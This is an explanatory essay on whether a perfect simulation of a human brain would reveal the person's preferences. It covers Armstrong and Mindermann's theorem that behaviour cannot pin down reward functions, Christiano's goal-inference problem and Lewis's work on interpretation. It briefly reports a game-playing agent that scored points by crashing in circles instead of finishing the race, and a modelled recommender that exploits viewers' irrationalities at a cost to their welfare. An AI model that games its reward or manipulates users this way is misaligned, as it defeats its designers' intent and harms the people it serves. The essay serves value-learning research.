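# Does a perfect simulation of a human brain reveal the person's preferences?

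## What the question asks

Philosophers of mind and machine-learning researchers have both asked whether a perfect simulation of a human brain would show what the person wants. For philosophers, the question comes from an older one about how beliefs and desires relate to the physical facts about a person. The machine-learning researchers work on value learning, the problem of how a machine could find out what people want. They treat the simulated brain as a limiting case, because nobody could have more data about what goes on in someone's head. If even that much data leaves the person's preferences open, better brain scanners and longer observation will not settle them on their own.

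An online discussion of this disagreement in 2022 followed a post by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, about an alien who studies human beings. She decides that people mean what they say in public and under strong emotion, and that their calm private remarks are social convention. The evidence seems to support her. People praise the powerful in public and defer to them, so she concludes that their private mockery is insincere. When someone calmly takes her aside to correct her, she dismisses the correction as another polite formula. Armstrong concluded that anyone who infers preferences from behaviour relies on assumptions that no amount of observation can supply.

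A commenter doubted that any physical thing could be unlearnable in this way, since one could simulate Armstrong and record his reaction to every input. Armstrong answered that neither a perfect predictive model of him nor a simulation of every particle in his brain would be enough to find his preferences, because preferences are an interpretation of a system.

A commenter objected, in effect, that they knew their own preferences, so a perfect simulation of their brain must encode those preferences somehow, and that it was strange to call an inference impossible when they made it all the time. Armstrong argued that people make this inference with a theory of mind, a shared human capacity for reading goals and mistakes in others and in themselves, and that a reasoner without that capacity needs someone to supply it. The commenter partly agreed. Using the simulation would require picking out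 the part of it that "feels like" it has values, which looked like the same problem again.

### The terms

In this report, a perfect simulation is a running copy of a brain that reproduces the brain's internal states and outputs for every possible input. Unlike a recording of the person's life, the copy must respond correctly to situations the person never meets. Nobody has built one of a human brain, but the argument only requires supposing that one exists.

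Suppose someone has a perfect simulation of Ana's brain. Most nights at eleven, Ana says she is going to bed, then watches another episode of a series until half past twelve. In the morning she regrets it. Does she prefer the episode or the sleep?

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for interdisciplinary research, distinguishes it from a desire, which has a single object. Ana plainly desires both the episode and the sleep, but it is unclear which she prefers. One could ask her, which yields what social scientists call a stated preference, but people do not always answer honestly, and the wording of a question can sway them. One could also watch her and treat her choice as a revealed preference. That works if she chooses rationally, but her regret is some reason to think she does not.

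In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On his definition, the simulation would reveal all of Ana's preferences, because it would show every choice she would make. But economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the view that preferences are rankings in the mind now seems to dominate in both economics and psychology. The dispute over simulated brains concerns preferences in this psychological sense, which allows for Ana to choose something she ranks lower.

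Her policy is what she would do in every situation. It includes her usual choice at eleven o'clock, and what she would do if the series ended, a friend rang, a doctor warned her about her heart, or someone offered her ten pounds to switch off the television.

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Someone with *black-box knowledge* of Ana knows only her policy. He can predict when she will press play, but doesn't know what happens in her brain before she does. *White-box knowledge* adds the mechanism, including which cells fire as the credits roll, where they send their signals, and how those signals move her thumb on the remote control, but not what any part means. *Labelled white-box knowledge*, which Armstrong calls "structured white-box", adds those meanings. One circuit carries her belief that she has to be up at seven, another carries her preference for sleep,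 and a third selects the action. Software has the same three levels, which are a compiled program that programmers can run but not read, source code with random strings in place of all the names, and the same code with sensible names.

A perfect simulation gives complete black-box knowledge of a brain (its behaviour) and complete white-box knowledge (its mechanism), but it doesn't label anything as a preference or a feeling. The disagreement is about whether these labels follow from the mechanism or whether someone has to supply them from outside. Ordinary people apply such labels to one another with some confidence ("she's tired, she wants to go home") based on behaviour, even though they know almost nothing about the mechanism that produces it.

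### Fixing, revealing and finding out in practice

The 2022 exchange mixes several questions. One is whether the physical facts *fix* Ana's preferences. They do if no two physically identical cases could differ in what the person prefers. Another is whether the facts *reveal* her preferences, that is, whether an ideal reasoner who knew them all, with unlimited time and faultless logic but no other premises, could work the preferences out. A third, practical question is whether any real investigator could do so.

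Facts can determine something without revealing it. When a multiple-choice exam is marked with a given key, identical answer sheets always get the same mark, so the sheet determines the mark. But someone who has the sheet and not the key cannot work out the mark, even if they know every physical detail of the sheet.

Ana's case could be similar. Suppose a person prefers whatever she would endorse on calm reflection, and Ana would endorse going to bed. Then every exact duplicate of Ana prefers sleep, and the physical facts fix her preference. Someone who knows all of those facts, including what she would endorse, still needs the rule that reflection outranks behaviour to infer her preference. If he uses the opposite rule, he will wrongly conclude that she prefers the episode, and he won't find the error by checking the facts about her brain.

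One reply is that the rule linking brain states to preferences is part of the meaning of the word "prefer", so an ideal reasoner who understands the word already knows the rule. The philosopher David Lewis gave the general problem its standard form. He called it radical interpretation, the task of deriving a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from physical facts alone.

The commenter's argument looks strongest as a case that the brain fixes preferences, rather than reveals them. If Ana's knowledge of her own preferences depends only on her brain, a duplicate brain should have the same preferences. Armstrong could accept a version of this, since any single way of interpreting brains assigns identical preferences to identical brains. But he denies that the brain determines which interpretation to use. If the physical facts about a brain reveal preferences, however, they must also fix them.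 Someone reasoning from those facts alone must reach the same verdict about two identical brains, and if their preferences differed, one verdict would be false.

The practical question is also separate, because real investigators bring assumptions. A friend who watches Ana yawn through the credits will conclude that she would rather have slept. He is probably right, but he did not derive this from physics. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the similar example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is likely to be angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Getting from physical or behavioural facts to preferences in this way takes an assumption that those facts do not supply, even if most people would find it too obvious to state. So the simulation might fail to reveal preferences in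 the strict sense but still let an investigator with suitable assumptions infer them quite well. It is hard to say how many assumptions that would take, and Armstrong left open whether a few simple ones would be enough or whether the list would be long and subtle.

The phrase "the physical facts" is also ambiguous, because it could cover Ana's brain alone or her brain together with its surroundings. The metal spring in a thermostat moves the same way whether its switch is wired to a heater or an air conditioner, so the spring alone does not settle whether the device warms or cools the room. Ana's preferences concern beds and television series, which are outside her skull. One could therefore hold that her brain fixes what she prefers only together with its surroundings. A simulation that responds correctly to every input partly answers this worry, but whoever runs it still has to know which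 pattern of input corresponds to a bedroom at eleven at night.

### Realism and interpretivism

Realism about preferences is the view that preferences are particular states or processes in the brain. For a realist, if Ana prefers sleep, that is as much a fact about her as her blood pressure, and it doesn't depend on how other people interpret her.

Interpretivism is the view that a person has a preference when the right rules of interpretation assign it to her. On this view, Ana prefers sleep if the best overall account of what she does, says and thinks includes that preference. No single part of her brain has to correspond to it.

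If realism is true, the simulation contains Ana's preferences, because it reproduces every state she has. Recognising them may be very hard, in the way that identifying the function of an unfamiliar organ is hard for an anatomist. If interpretivism is true, nobody can find her preferences just by searching the simulation, because they also depend on rules of interpretation. An ideal reasoner could still infer the preferences from the simulation if he could work out the rules by thought alone, but not if the rules reflect something about the interpreters.

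Armstrong takes the second of these interpretivist lines. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* he writes that an agent's having certain preferences "is not a fact about the world". He describes it as a stance that observers take for some purpose, and says human observers tend to agree because evolution gave them similar capacities for empathy. A commenter there replied that temperatures can be mapped onto numbers in many ways, including ways that give hotter things smaller numbers, yet some things are still objectively hotter than others. Similarly, perhaps the many possible preference functions for Ana show only that there are many ways to write down her preferences.

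The comparison with temperature is a good one. Physicists can tell which of two bodies is hotter without choosing a scale, because heat flows from the hotter body to the colder one. So a realist needs something in the brain that similarly determines which of two things a person wants more, even in cases like Ana's, where the rival accounts disagree about the order of her preferences and not only about the numbers assigned to them.

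Both views assume there is a ranking to find or assign. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) proposes instead that a person constructs preferences as the brain completes patterns from memory, social context and a sense of identity. Ana might then have no lasting ranking of sleep and the episode, only one she constructs on the sofa and another she constructs the next morning.

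### How the question arose

The question came out of a practical problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Programmers often hand-write the reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent wants each state and action. A small mistake in this function can produce strange behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a system that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and never finished the course, because it had found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing round in circles.

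In inverse reinforcement learning, the programmer lets the machine infer the reward function from what people do. For many purposes, this works better than plain imitation. A machine that only copied Ana would also stay up too late, but one that had correctly inferred her goals could pursue them better than she does, including in surroundings she had never been in.

The inference requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. The usual one is that people act optimally, or make random errors but still choose better actions more often. But human errors are not just random. Ana errs in the same direction every night, so a method that expects only random errors will conclude that she prefers television. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tried more realistic models of human decision-making. Its experiments with human subjects gave little support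 to the rule that people value most what they choose most often, and the more realistic models inferred preferences more accurately. However, accuracy was measured against what human judges inferred, and the paper lists finding another standard among the priorities for further work. A machine that passes such a test agrees with people's judgments of one another, but the test doesn't check whether those judgments are correct.

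Armstrong and Mindermann asked what would happen if data were no obstacle at all. They gave their imaginary observer perfect knowledge of the human's policy and environment, so that further watching could teach it nothing. In their notation a *planner* $p$ is a function that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Ana's policy could come from a preference for sleep and a planner with poor self-control, or from a preference for the episode and a competent planner. Each combination is a *planner-reward pair*, and the paper's result is that an observer cannot tell from the policy which pair is correct, even by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

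A simulated brain gives the observer more than a policy, so the 2017 paper's result about behaviour and policy does not yet cover it, and the claim about the brain needs a separate argument. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* distinguishes that result from a later post's, which extended the conclusion to an agent's full algorithm. In the 2022 discussion, Armstrong cited the 2017 paper for both claims, though he added that the point held "to a lesser extent" for models of his internals.

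Gorman and Armstrong built a small model that shows why this matters in practice. A recommendation system picks one video a day for a user out of a thousand. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, relate to the user's preferences, and five others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit irrationalities. Both sets affect the chance that the user watches to the end, but only the preference features affect how much good the video does. The model sets the value of doing something else at zero. Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system with full knowledge of both sets of features, and therefore of the users' policies, got its video watched to the end about 77 per cent of the time and gave users a value of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video the user would most prefer got 46 per cent and gave users a value of about +3.

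The direction of the results matters more than the exact figures, which reflect the constants that Gorman and Armstrong chose, because a system that could predict Ana perfectly would know which cliff-hanger keeps her on the sofa, and that knowledge alone would not do her any good. But the model starts with the features already sorted into preferences and irrationalities, whereas someone who had only the copy of Ana's brain would have to sort them first.

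## The argument that a perfect copy must contain the preferences

The commenter's objection to Armstrong is easier to test as a list of steps. If Ana makes it about herself, it runs:

1. I know what I prefer.
2. My brain stores that knowledge.
3. A perfect copy of my brain stores it too.
4. So someone who had the copy could recover my preferences from it.

Ana is sometimes wrong about herself, but the argument doesn't depend on her always being right. Armstrong's claim covers all preferences, so a single clear case would count against it. She surely knows, for example, that she would rather drink her tea than spill it in her lap.

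Another problem is that an investigator may be unable to tell from the copy whether Ana knows that she prefers sleep or only believes it. If she knows it, then she does prefer sleep, because nobody can know something false. But her brain might look much the same if she had only talked herself into believing it. At most, the investigator could find that Ana believes she prefers sleep, and even that assumes he can recognise a belief in the copy. To call the belief knowledge, he would already have to know what she prefers.

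"Stores" can also mislead, because it suggests a file with a separate entry for each preference. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, compares two ways of recording that Collingwood, a suburb of Melbourne, is east of Fitzroy. If the record is a written sentence, one can tear that sentence out of the page. If it is a map, any scrap that shows the fact also shows other things, such as the street along the border. Lewis thinks everyday psychology leaves open whether the mind is more like the sentence or the map. If Ana's brain is more like the map, no part of it will hold only her preference for sleep. That makes the preference harder to find but doesn't refute the argument, since people can still read a single fact from a map.

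The step from the brain to the copy holds even if a computer simulating Ana would not itself want anything. Forecasters can likewise learn where rain will fall from a simulated storm, though the simulation produces no rain.

### From stored to recoverable

The argument's remaining step is that if something is stored, someone else can recover it. This can fail with a cipher. Suppose Ana encrypts the word SLEEP with a one-time pad, a list of random shifts along the alphabet, one for each letter. The result is five meaningless letters. Her pad turns them back into SLEEP, but another pad would turn them into WATCH, and there is a pad for every other five-letter word. Someone who has only the letters can't tell which word she wrote, however clever they are.

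The commenter can reasonably reply that whatever Ana uses to read her own states is also in her brain, so a perfect copy includes it. When she asks herself what she would have preferred, some of her circuits turn a stored state into words, and the copy has those circuits too. Someone could run the copy, ask it the same question, and hear that it would rather have slept.

But he hears a sentence in Ana's language, which is physically only a pattern of sound. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how to interpret a man called Karl from the physical facts alone. One could learn that "ownsnay isyay itewhay" expresses something Karl believes without learning that he believes snow is white. Lewis therefore treats finding a person's attitudes as expressed in his own language and finding them as expressed in ours as separate problems. A reasoner who has translated Ana's sentence must still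 decide whether it counts for more than what her thumb did on the remote control, and Armstrong's alien got that kind of decision wrong.

Even a labelled signal in the brain would not be enough to establish what someone believes. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a walker who glimpses a rabbit, thinks nothing of it and forgets it by the end of the walk. He briefly believed there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing in his behaviour showed it. Byrne argues that even if an observer could look into the walker's head and see a light bulb marked "rabbit" come on at that moment, the observer could not tell *a priori*, by reasoning alone, that the walker had the belief. A simulation would help with one part of this problem. The walker would have mentioned the rabbit if he had met a rabbit hunter. Nobody can learn this by watching what actually happens, but an observer with the copy can stage the meeting.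 The observer would then have one more fact about what the walker would say, and would have to interpret that too.

The commenter also argued that they infer their own preferences all the time. But Ana knows almost nothing about her neurons, and she doesn't work out her preferences from the physical facts when she tells you what they are. Her success is evidence that some process in her brain gives mostly correct answers about her preferences, not that anyone can infer them from the physical facts. A reasoner who has only the copy doesn't know which process that is, or that its answers are correct.

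### What supervenience settles

The commenter also argued that once an algorithm is specified, no further information is needed to say how it feels from the inside. Philosophers would call this a claim of *supervenience*. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference.

In his paper on Karl, Lewis calls the whole truth about Karl as a physical system P. P covers how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, the same facts about each of his parts down to the charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis takes for granted that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. He calls this a "minimal materialism". It is minimal because P may include the physics of astral bodies, if Karl has one, and because Lewis doesn't require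 that anyone could state facts about desire in the language of physics.

Lewis needed to assume that the physical facts determine the mental ones because he was asking how they do so, not how anyone could find out the mental facts. He does imagine a "mighty knower" who works out Karl's desires from P, the physical facts about Karl, but only to dramatise the problem, and he lets this knower start with the principles that connect physical facts to desires.

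Lewis later illustrated supervenience with a grid of a million tiny spots, each light or dark, that together make up a picture. The picture cannot change unless some of the spots do, and Lewis says it is nothing over and above them. The same example shows how little supervenience gives to someone who is searching. Take a grid of only four spots. It has 16 possible patterns, and a property of the picture, in the widest sense, is any way of dividing those patterns into the ones that have it and the ones that lack it. There are $2^{16}$ ways of doing that, or 65,536. For a million spots the number is

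$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

and it includes every property that anyone would ever notice in a picture, along with a vastly larger number that nobody could name or detect. Ana's preference for sleep is a feature of her brain in this sense. So is whatever a perverse interpreter would call her preference if he took all regrets for boasts. Both supervene on her neurons, and a perfect copy reproduces both. Lewis concluded that mental features must be simple in some way that lets people keep track of them, and that it takes an analysis of our mental vocabulary to say which features those are.

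Byrne shows that supervenience also holds under interpretivism, so it does not favour realism about preferences. In his version of interpretivism, the right interpretation is the one that a suitably informed ideal interpreter would give. She would judge two people differently only if they or their surroundings differed physically. Since her judgments match the facts, there can be no difference in belief or desire without a physical difference. One worry is that she might be free to decide a borderline case either way, and so judge two duplicates differently. Byrne answers that she should then say of both that it is indeterminate whether they have the belief. He later rejects interpretivism on other grounds.

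A realist and an interpretivist can therefore both agree with the commenter that Ana's exact duplicate, in the same surroundings, would prefer whatever Ana prefers, even though they disagree about what makes this true.

### Whether the preferences follow by reasoning alone

Suppose a reasoner knows every physical fact and understands the word "prefers". If he could work out what Ana prefers without learning anything else from experience, the physical truths would entail the truth about her preferences *a priori*.

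The best-known dispute about entailments of this kind concerns water. Block and Stalnaker (1999), in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that truths about water and life do not follow *a priori* from truths about particles, even though water and life are physical. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, replied that they do follow. They argued that a reasoner who knew the position and motion of every particle could work out the shape, composition and behaviour of every larger object. If the reasoner also knew the facts about experience, they could work out how each object would look. Anyone who has the concept of water could then identify which objects are water.

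He would not need a definition to do it. In one of their examples, Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can tell that Smith's belief is true but isn't knowledge, even though philosophers have tried for decades to define knowledge without agreeing on a definition.

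If "prefers" works in the same way, an ideal reasoner who has the concept could infer Ana's preferences from the facts, and the commenter would be right about that reasoner. If Block and Stalnaker's answer applies to preferences, the reasoner would need a further link that people learn from experience. The physical facts could then determine what Ana prefers even though the reasoner couldn't infer it from those facts alone.

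The water example doesn't extend easily to preferences, though. Chalmers and Jackson limit their thesis to truths outside the psychological, social and evaluative domains, and preferences are at least psychological. They take no side on whether physical truths entail truths about conscious experience. They give their reasoner all the truths about what everyone's experiences are like, which nobody gets with a copy of a brain. If preferring something is partly a matter of how it feels, their reasoner already has some of the relevant facts. The example about Smith also starts from facts described in mental terms, namely what he believes and infers. It shows that one can get from some mental facts to another, which is a much smaller step than getting there from facts about neurons.

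*Blocking the A Priori Passage*, a reply to Chalmers and Jackson, objects that their reasoner can deduce facts about water from facts about particles only if he already has principles connecting the two, and that they cannot explain where he gets these principles without making their thesis trivial. The same objection seems stronger for preferences. If understanding "prefers" includes knowing that calm regret usually counts for more than a tired impulse, then a reasoner who understands the word can make progress in working out what Ana prefers. But Armstrong would say that this knowledge is the theory of mind he wanted someone to supply. The two sides would then agree about what the reasoner can do, and disagree only about whether his concept of preference counts as an added assumption.

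Lewis thought that one more physical truth could close any gap of this kind. The word "boils" may get its meaning partly from whichever physical process turned out to occur in kettles, so nobody can tell from physics and the dictionary alone that this process is boiling. Lewis adds the truth about what the word actually refers to. If everything supervenes on the physical, that truth does too, and together with the rest of physics it entails *a priori* that the kettle is boiling. For "prefers", however, the extra truth would be at least partly about people other than Ana who use the word.

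### Whether the brain alone is enough

Two thought experiments from the 1970s suggest that what a person's attitudes are about depends on things outside the skull. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes is a different compound, XYZ. Oscar lives on Earth and his double, whom Lewis calls Twoscar, lives on Twin Earth. Oscar believes that water falls from clouds, while Twoscar, who has never come across water, believes it of XYZ. Now make them both thirsty. Oscar would rather have a glass of water than a beer, and Twoscar would rather have a glass of XYZ than a beer, although their brains match. (Real brains are mostly water, so the match cannot be exact, but one can run the same story with aluminium and molybdenum.)

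Tyler Burge's 1979 example depends on how other people use words. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the man with the same body and the same history, but in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has beliefs about the wider condition and none about arthritis.

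Suppose this man would rather be rid of what he calls arthritis than of his eczema, and a drug clears up his joints but does nothing for his thigh. The drug would fully satisfy his preference in our community but only partly satisfy it in the other, and you could not determine which from a scan of his brain. Chalmers and Jackson give a similar example about a name. The astronomer Leverrier used "Neptune" for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, while in their example his wife knew Neptune only as something her husband was looking for. If she hoped he would find it, someone with a copy of her brain, even a fully labelled one, could not tell which planet she meant without learning about him.

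Lewis accepted that people often describe attitudes in this outward-looking way but denied that it is the basic way. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) discusses Saul Kripke's character Pierre, who has heard of a city under the name "Londres" and believes it is pretty. The city is London, so Pierre believes that London is pretty. If his surroundings had been different but his psychology the same, the city he heard of as "Londres" might have been Bristol. Lewis wanted an interpretation to assign Pierre the same belief in both cases, namely that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. Philosophers call this the *narrow* content of the belief and call the content that mentions London itself *wide*.

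A desire to visit the city would divide into narrow and wide parts in the same way. Knowing the narrow part is enough to predict that Pierre will ask for a ticket to "Londres", but buying him the right ticket requires knowing the wide part.

Lewis's main argument for narrow content applies directly to simulations. He describes a brain in a bottle that matches yours exactly but has only ever been in contact with the computer that feeds it a virtual world. If all content were wide, you and that brain would have no beliefs in common. Lewis thought this was absurd and that the brain must, in some good sense, believe what you do. A simulation of Ana is in much the same position. If all content were wide, the copy could not want to go to bed, because it has never had any contact with beds.

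These cases all change what a preference is about, but not how the person ranks the options. Oscar and Twoscar both rank the clear liquid above the beer. An investigator could learn most of what they wanted to know about Ana's evenings from how she ranks what she calls "sleep" and what she calls "another episode".

### Others of the same kind

Lewis's other correction to his 1974 paper is more fundamental because it affects which states count as preferences. He had asked how the facts about Karl determine what Karl desires. In the postscripts he called that "unduly individualistic" and said the best interpretation of Karl depends on others of his kind.

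Lewis's example is a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose a defective 58C can still get into this state, but the state no longer does its usual job. Someone who examined only that machine would have no reason to connect the state with the number. Lewis says the machine still has the number in its register when it is in this state, because it is a 58C. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in people generally, even if the best interpretation of Karl by himself would not include that desire.

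Ana could be a case like this. Suppose that in most people a certain pattern of brain activity builds up in the evening and sends them to bed, but that in Ana, because of unusual wiring, it builds up without sending her to bed. Nothing in her brain alone marks the pattern as a preference for sleep. If we interpret her as one human being among others, it may be a preference for sleep that lacks its usual effect. The fact that she is human could then help determine whether she prefers the sleep or the episode, although her surroundings in the Twin Earth sense could not.

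Lewis allowed exceptions only if they are rare, because a state that usually failed to play its usual role would no longer deserve the name. He also admitted that it may be unclear which kind is relevant. Ana belongs to humanity, but also to the narrower class of people who sleep badly, and the two may suggest different interpretations. He added that if human brains differed enough in their hardware, the relevant kind might contain only Karl and versions of him in other circumstances. In that case a simulation would work very well, because it can show how Ana would respond in any circumstances we choose.

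The postscript also changes what minimal materialism has to mean. A duplicate of Karl who belonged to a different kind of creature could have different desires, so the physical facts that fix Karl's desires must include facts about others. The commenter came close to this point when they noticed that they had been thinking only about humans, and that a method for inferring human values from a human brain would do worse on other kinds of mind. Anyone using such a method must know that the copy is human.

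An interpreter who wanted to read Ana's preferences from her copy would therefore need facts from outside her skull. To know what her preferences are about, the interpreter would need to know which people and things she has dealt with, how those around her use the words she borrows from them, and where she is. Chalmers and Jackson point out that if a universe contained both water and XYZ, a reader could not tell from even a complete description of it which planet he was on, so they add a "you are here" marker. If Lewis is right, the interpreter would also need to know how other human brains work to tell which of her states are preferences at all. A large enough simulation could include nearly all of this, for instance by covering Ana's town and everyone in it. But it would be unlabeled, like the copy of her brain, and the interpreter would have to make sense of several thousand people instead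 of one.

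## Why predicting everything a person does leaves their preferences open

An investigator who can't interpret Ana's neurons can still run the copy in any situation he likes and record what it does. He can learn her whole policy this way, but he can't work out what she wants from that policy alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this task the *easy goal inference problem* in a blog post. The solver gets unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable way to represent what the person wants, at least approximately. Christiano thought the problem was wide open, even though it is much easier than the real one, where data and computing power are both limited.

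Christiano thinks the difficulty comes from people's mistakes. Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts Ana perfectly. To do better than Ana on her own terms, a machine has to separate her errors from the behaviour it should keep. Predictive accuracy can't identify the errors, because the table predicts her good and bad decisions equally well. Christiano concluded that modelling a person's errors is the main part of the job, and that it is probably no easier than modelling human behaviour completely.

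A crude model of error is good enough for narrow tasks. Someone driving across town mostly wants to arrive, so treating their wrong turns as random does little harm. Christiano doubted that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help identify Ana's preferences either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, and she may not want children.

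### Cake and salad

Suppose Ana always eats cake when she is tired and salad when she is rested. Here are three readings of her behaviour:

- **Reading A:** she always wants salad, and fails to choose it when she is tired.
- **Reading B:** she always wants cake, and denies herself when she is rested.
- **Reading C:** she wants whatever she eats.

All three readings predict exactly the same meals. Suppose a helper serves her once when she is tired and once when she is rested, and scores a point each time he serves what she wants. If he serves salad both times, he scores 2 on Reading A, 0 on Reading B and 1 on Reading C. He could not find out which score he had earned by watching her eat for another year.

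Most people would probably pick Reading A, but many dieters would say they love cake and resist it while they have the energy, which is Reading B.

In Reading A, salad has a value of +1 and cake has a value of −1. Ana picks the food with the higher value when she is rested and the lower value when she is tired. Reading B swaps the two values and also reverses the rule, so she picks the lower value when she is rested and the higher value when she is tired. The two reversals cancel out, so Ana eats the same meals in both readings.

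### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no policy, however complicated, rules out any reward function. In their set-up, the person moves between states (such as tired and rested) by taking actions (such as eating cake), and the observer knows how each action changes the state. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. A state can include everything that has happened so far, so a policy can contain as much information as Christiano's table. Any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner.

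A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with a person's policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. In other words, someone with that reward function and that planner would do exactly what the person does. The first half of the theorem is:

> For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

To prove the first half, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function is then compatible with $\pi$, because $p$ turns each of them into $\pi$. The second half holds because if a planner can produce $\pi$ at all, some reward function makes it do so.

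The planner in the proof describes a person whose wants make no difference to what she does. Nobody thinks Ana is like that, which can make the proof look like a trick. But the planner reproduces her policy perfectly, so the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than her policy.

Assigning probabilities to the readings does not solve the problem. Ana's actual meals have a probability of 1 under both A and B, so an investigator who starts out thinking that A is three times as likely as B should, by Bayes's rule, still think so after ten thousand meals. His odds depend entirely on what he assumed about planners before he began.

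Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that are compatible with any policy whatever. They call these pairs degenerate:

- The person wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner, $p_\pi$, ignores it and returns $\pi$.
- The person wants exactly what she does. Her reward function, $R_\pi$, gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to every other action, and her "greedy" planner, $p_g$, takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is Reading C.
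- The person wants the opposite of what she does and fails every time. Her reward function is $-R_\pi$, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest reward.

There is also a reversed version of any compatible pair. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and the pair $(-p, -R)$ predicts the same behaviour as $(p, R)$ while reversing everything the person wants. Reading B comes from Reading A in this way.

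### How badly a helper can do

The helper might accept that he can't identify Ana's reward function and look for a strategy that does fairly well on all of them. To see how far this can go, define the *regret* of his strategy $h$ as the gap between the best expected total reward that any strategy could get and what his own gets:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(h, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{h}$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines that see only a corrupted version of their reward. For any strategy $h$,

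$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(h, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{h',\,R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(h', R)$$

So whatever the helper does, on some reward function he loses at least half as much as the worst possible strategy could lose.

For any reward function $R$, the best strategy for $-R$ is the worst strategy for $R$. The helper's regret on $R$ and his regret on $-R$ therefore add up to the difference in reward under $R$ between the best and worst strategies, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of that difference.

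With Ana's meals, the distance is two points. A helper who always serves salad loses nothing on Reading A and both points on Reading B. If he tosses a coin before each meal, he expects to lose one point on every reading, and no strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss. A helper with ordinary common sense would probably do much better than this worst case, but the bound applies to a helper who has only the policy to go on.

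### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that the investigator can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest planner-reward pair. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory when several fit all their data, a principle known as Occam's razor. The same principle lets learning algorithms avoid many similar results.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity.

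Take any pair $(p, R)$ that is compatible with Ana's policy, including whichever pair we would consider correct. A program for the pair becomes a program for her policy if we add one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function. So the policy is at most slightly more complex than the pair. A program for the policy, in turn, becomes a program for any of the degenerate pairs if we add a few lines. For Reading C, those lines would check whether an action matches the policy and pick the action that does. Writing $K$ for complexity, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the length of the added lines,

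$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\leq\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

The added lines are the same length however complicated the person is. A program for everything a human being would do must be enormous, so a few extra lines add little to its length. The degenerate pairs therefore have the minimum complexity or very close to it. The reversed pair differs from the original by two minus signs, so its complexity is almost the same as the original's.

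Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for any programming language in which the added lines are short. They did not prove that the reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about when people are being irrational, is more complex than the degenerate ones. Occam's razor favours the wrong answers if the reasonable pair is more complex, and cannot decide between them if it is equally simple. They conjecture that it is more complex and argue for this informally. They say a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

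One of their arguments is that people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify the size of this bias for each product and each person. Much of that is already in the policy, which includes what Ana would pay after seeing any number, but the policy doesn't specify how much of her offer is a mistake.

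They next argue that such verdicts vary. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values. So a particular division of Ana's behaviour into wants and mistakes would contain information about who made it and when. This is good evidence that the policy doesn't single out one reasonable pair, but weaker evidence that all the reasonable pairs are complex, since a short rule might still generate one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite people's failure to find a simple rule after thousands of years of looking, and call it indicative but not a proof.

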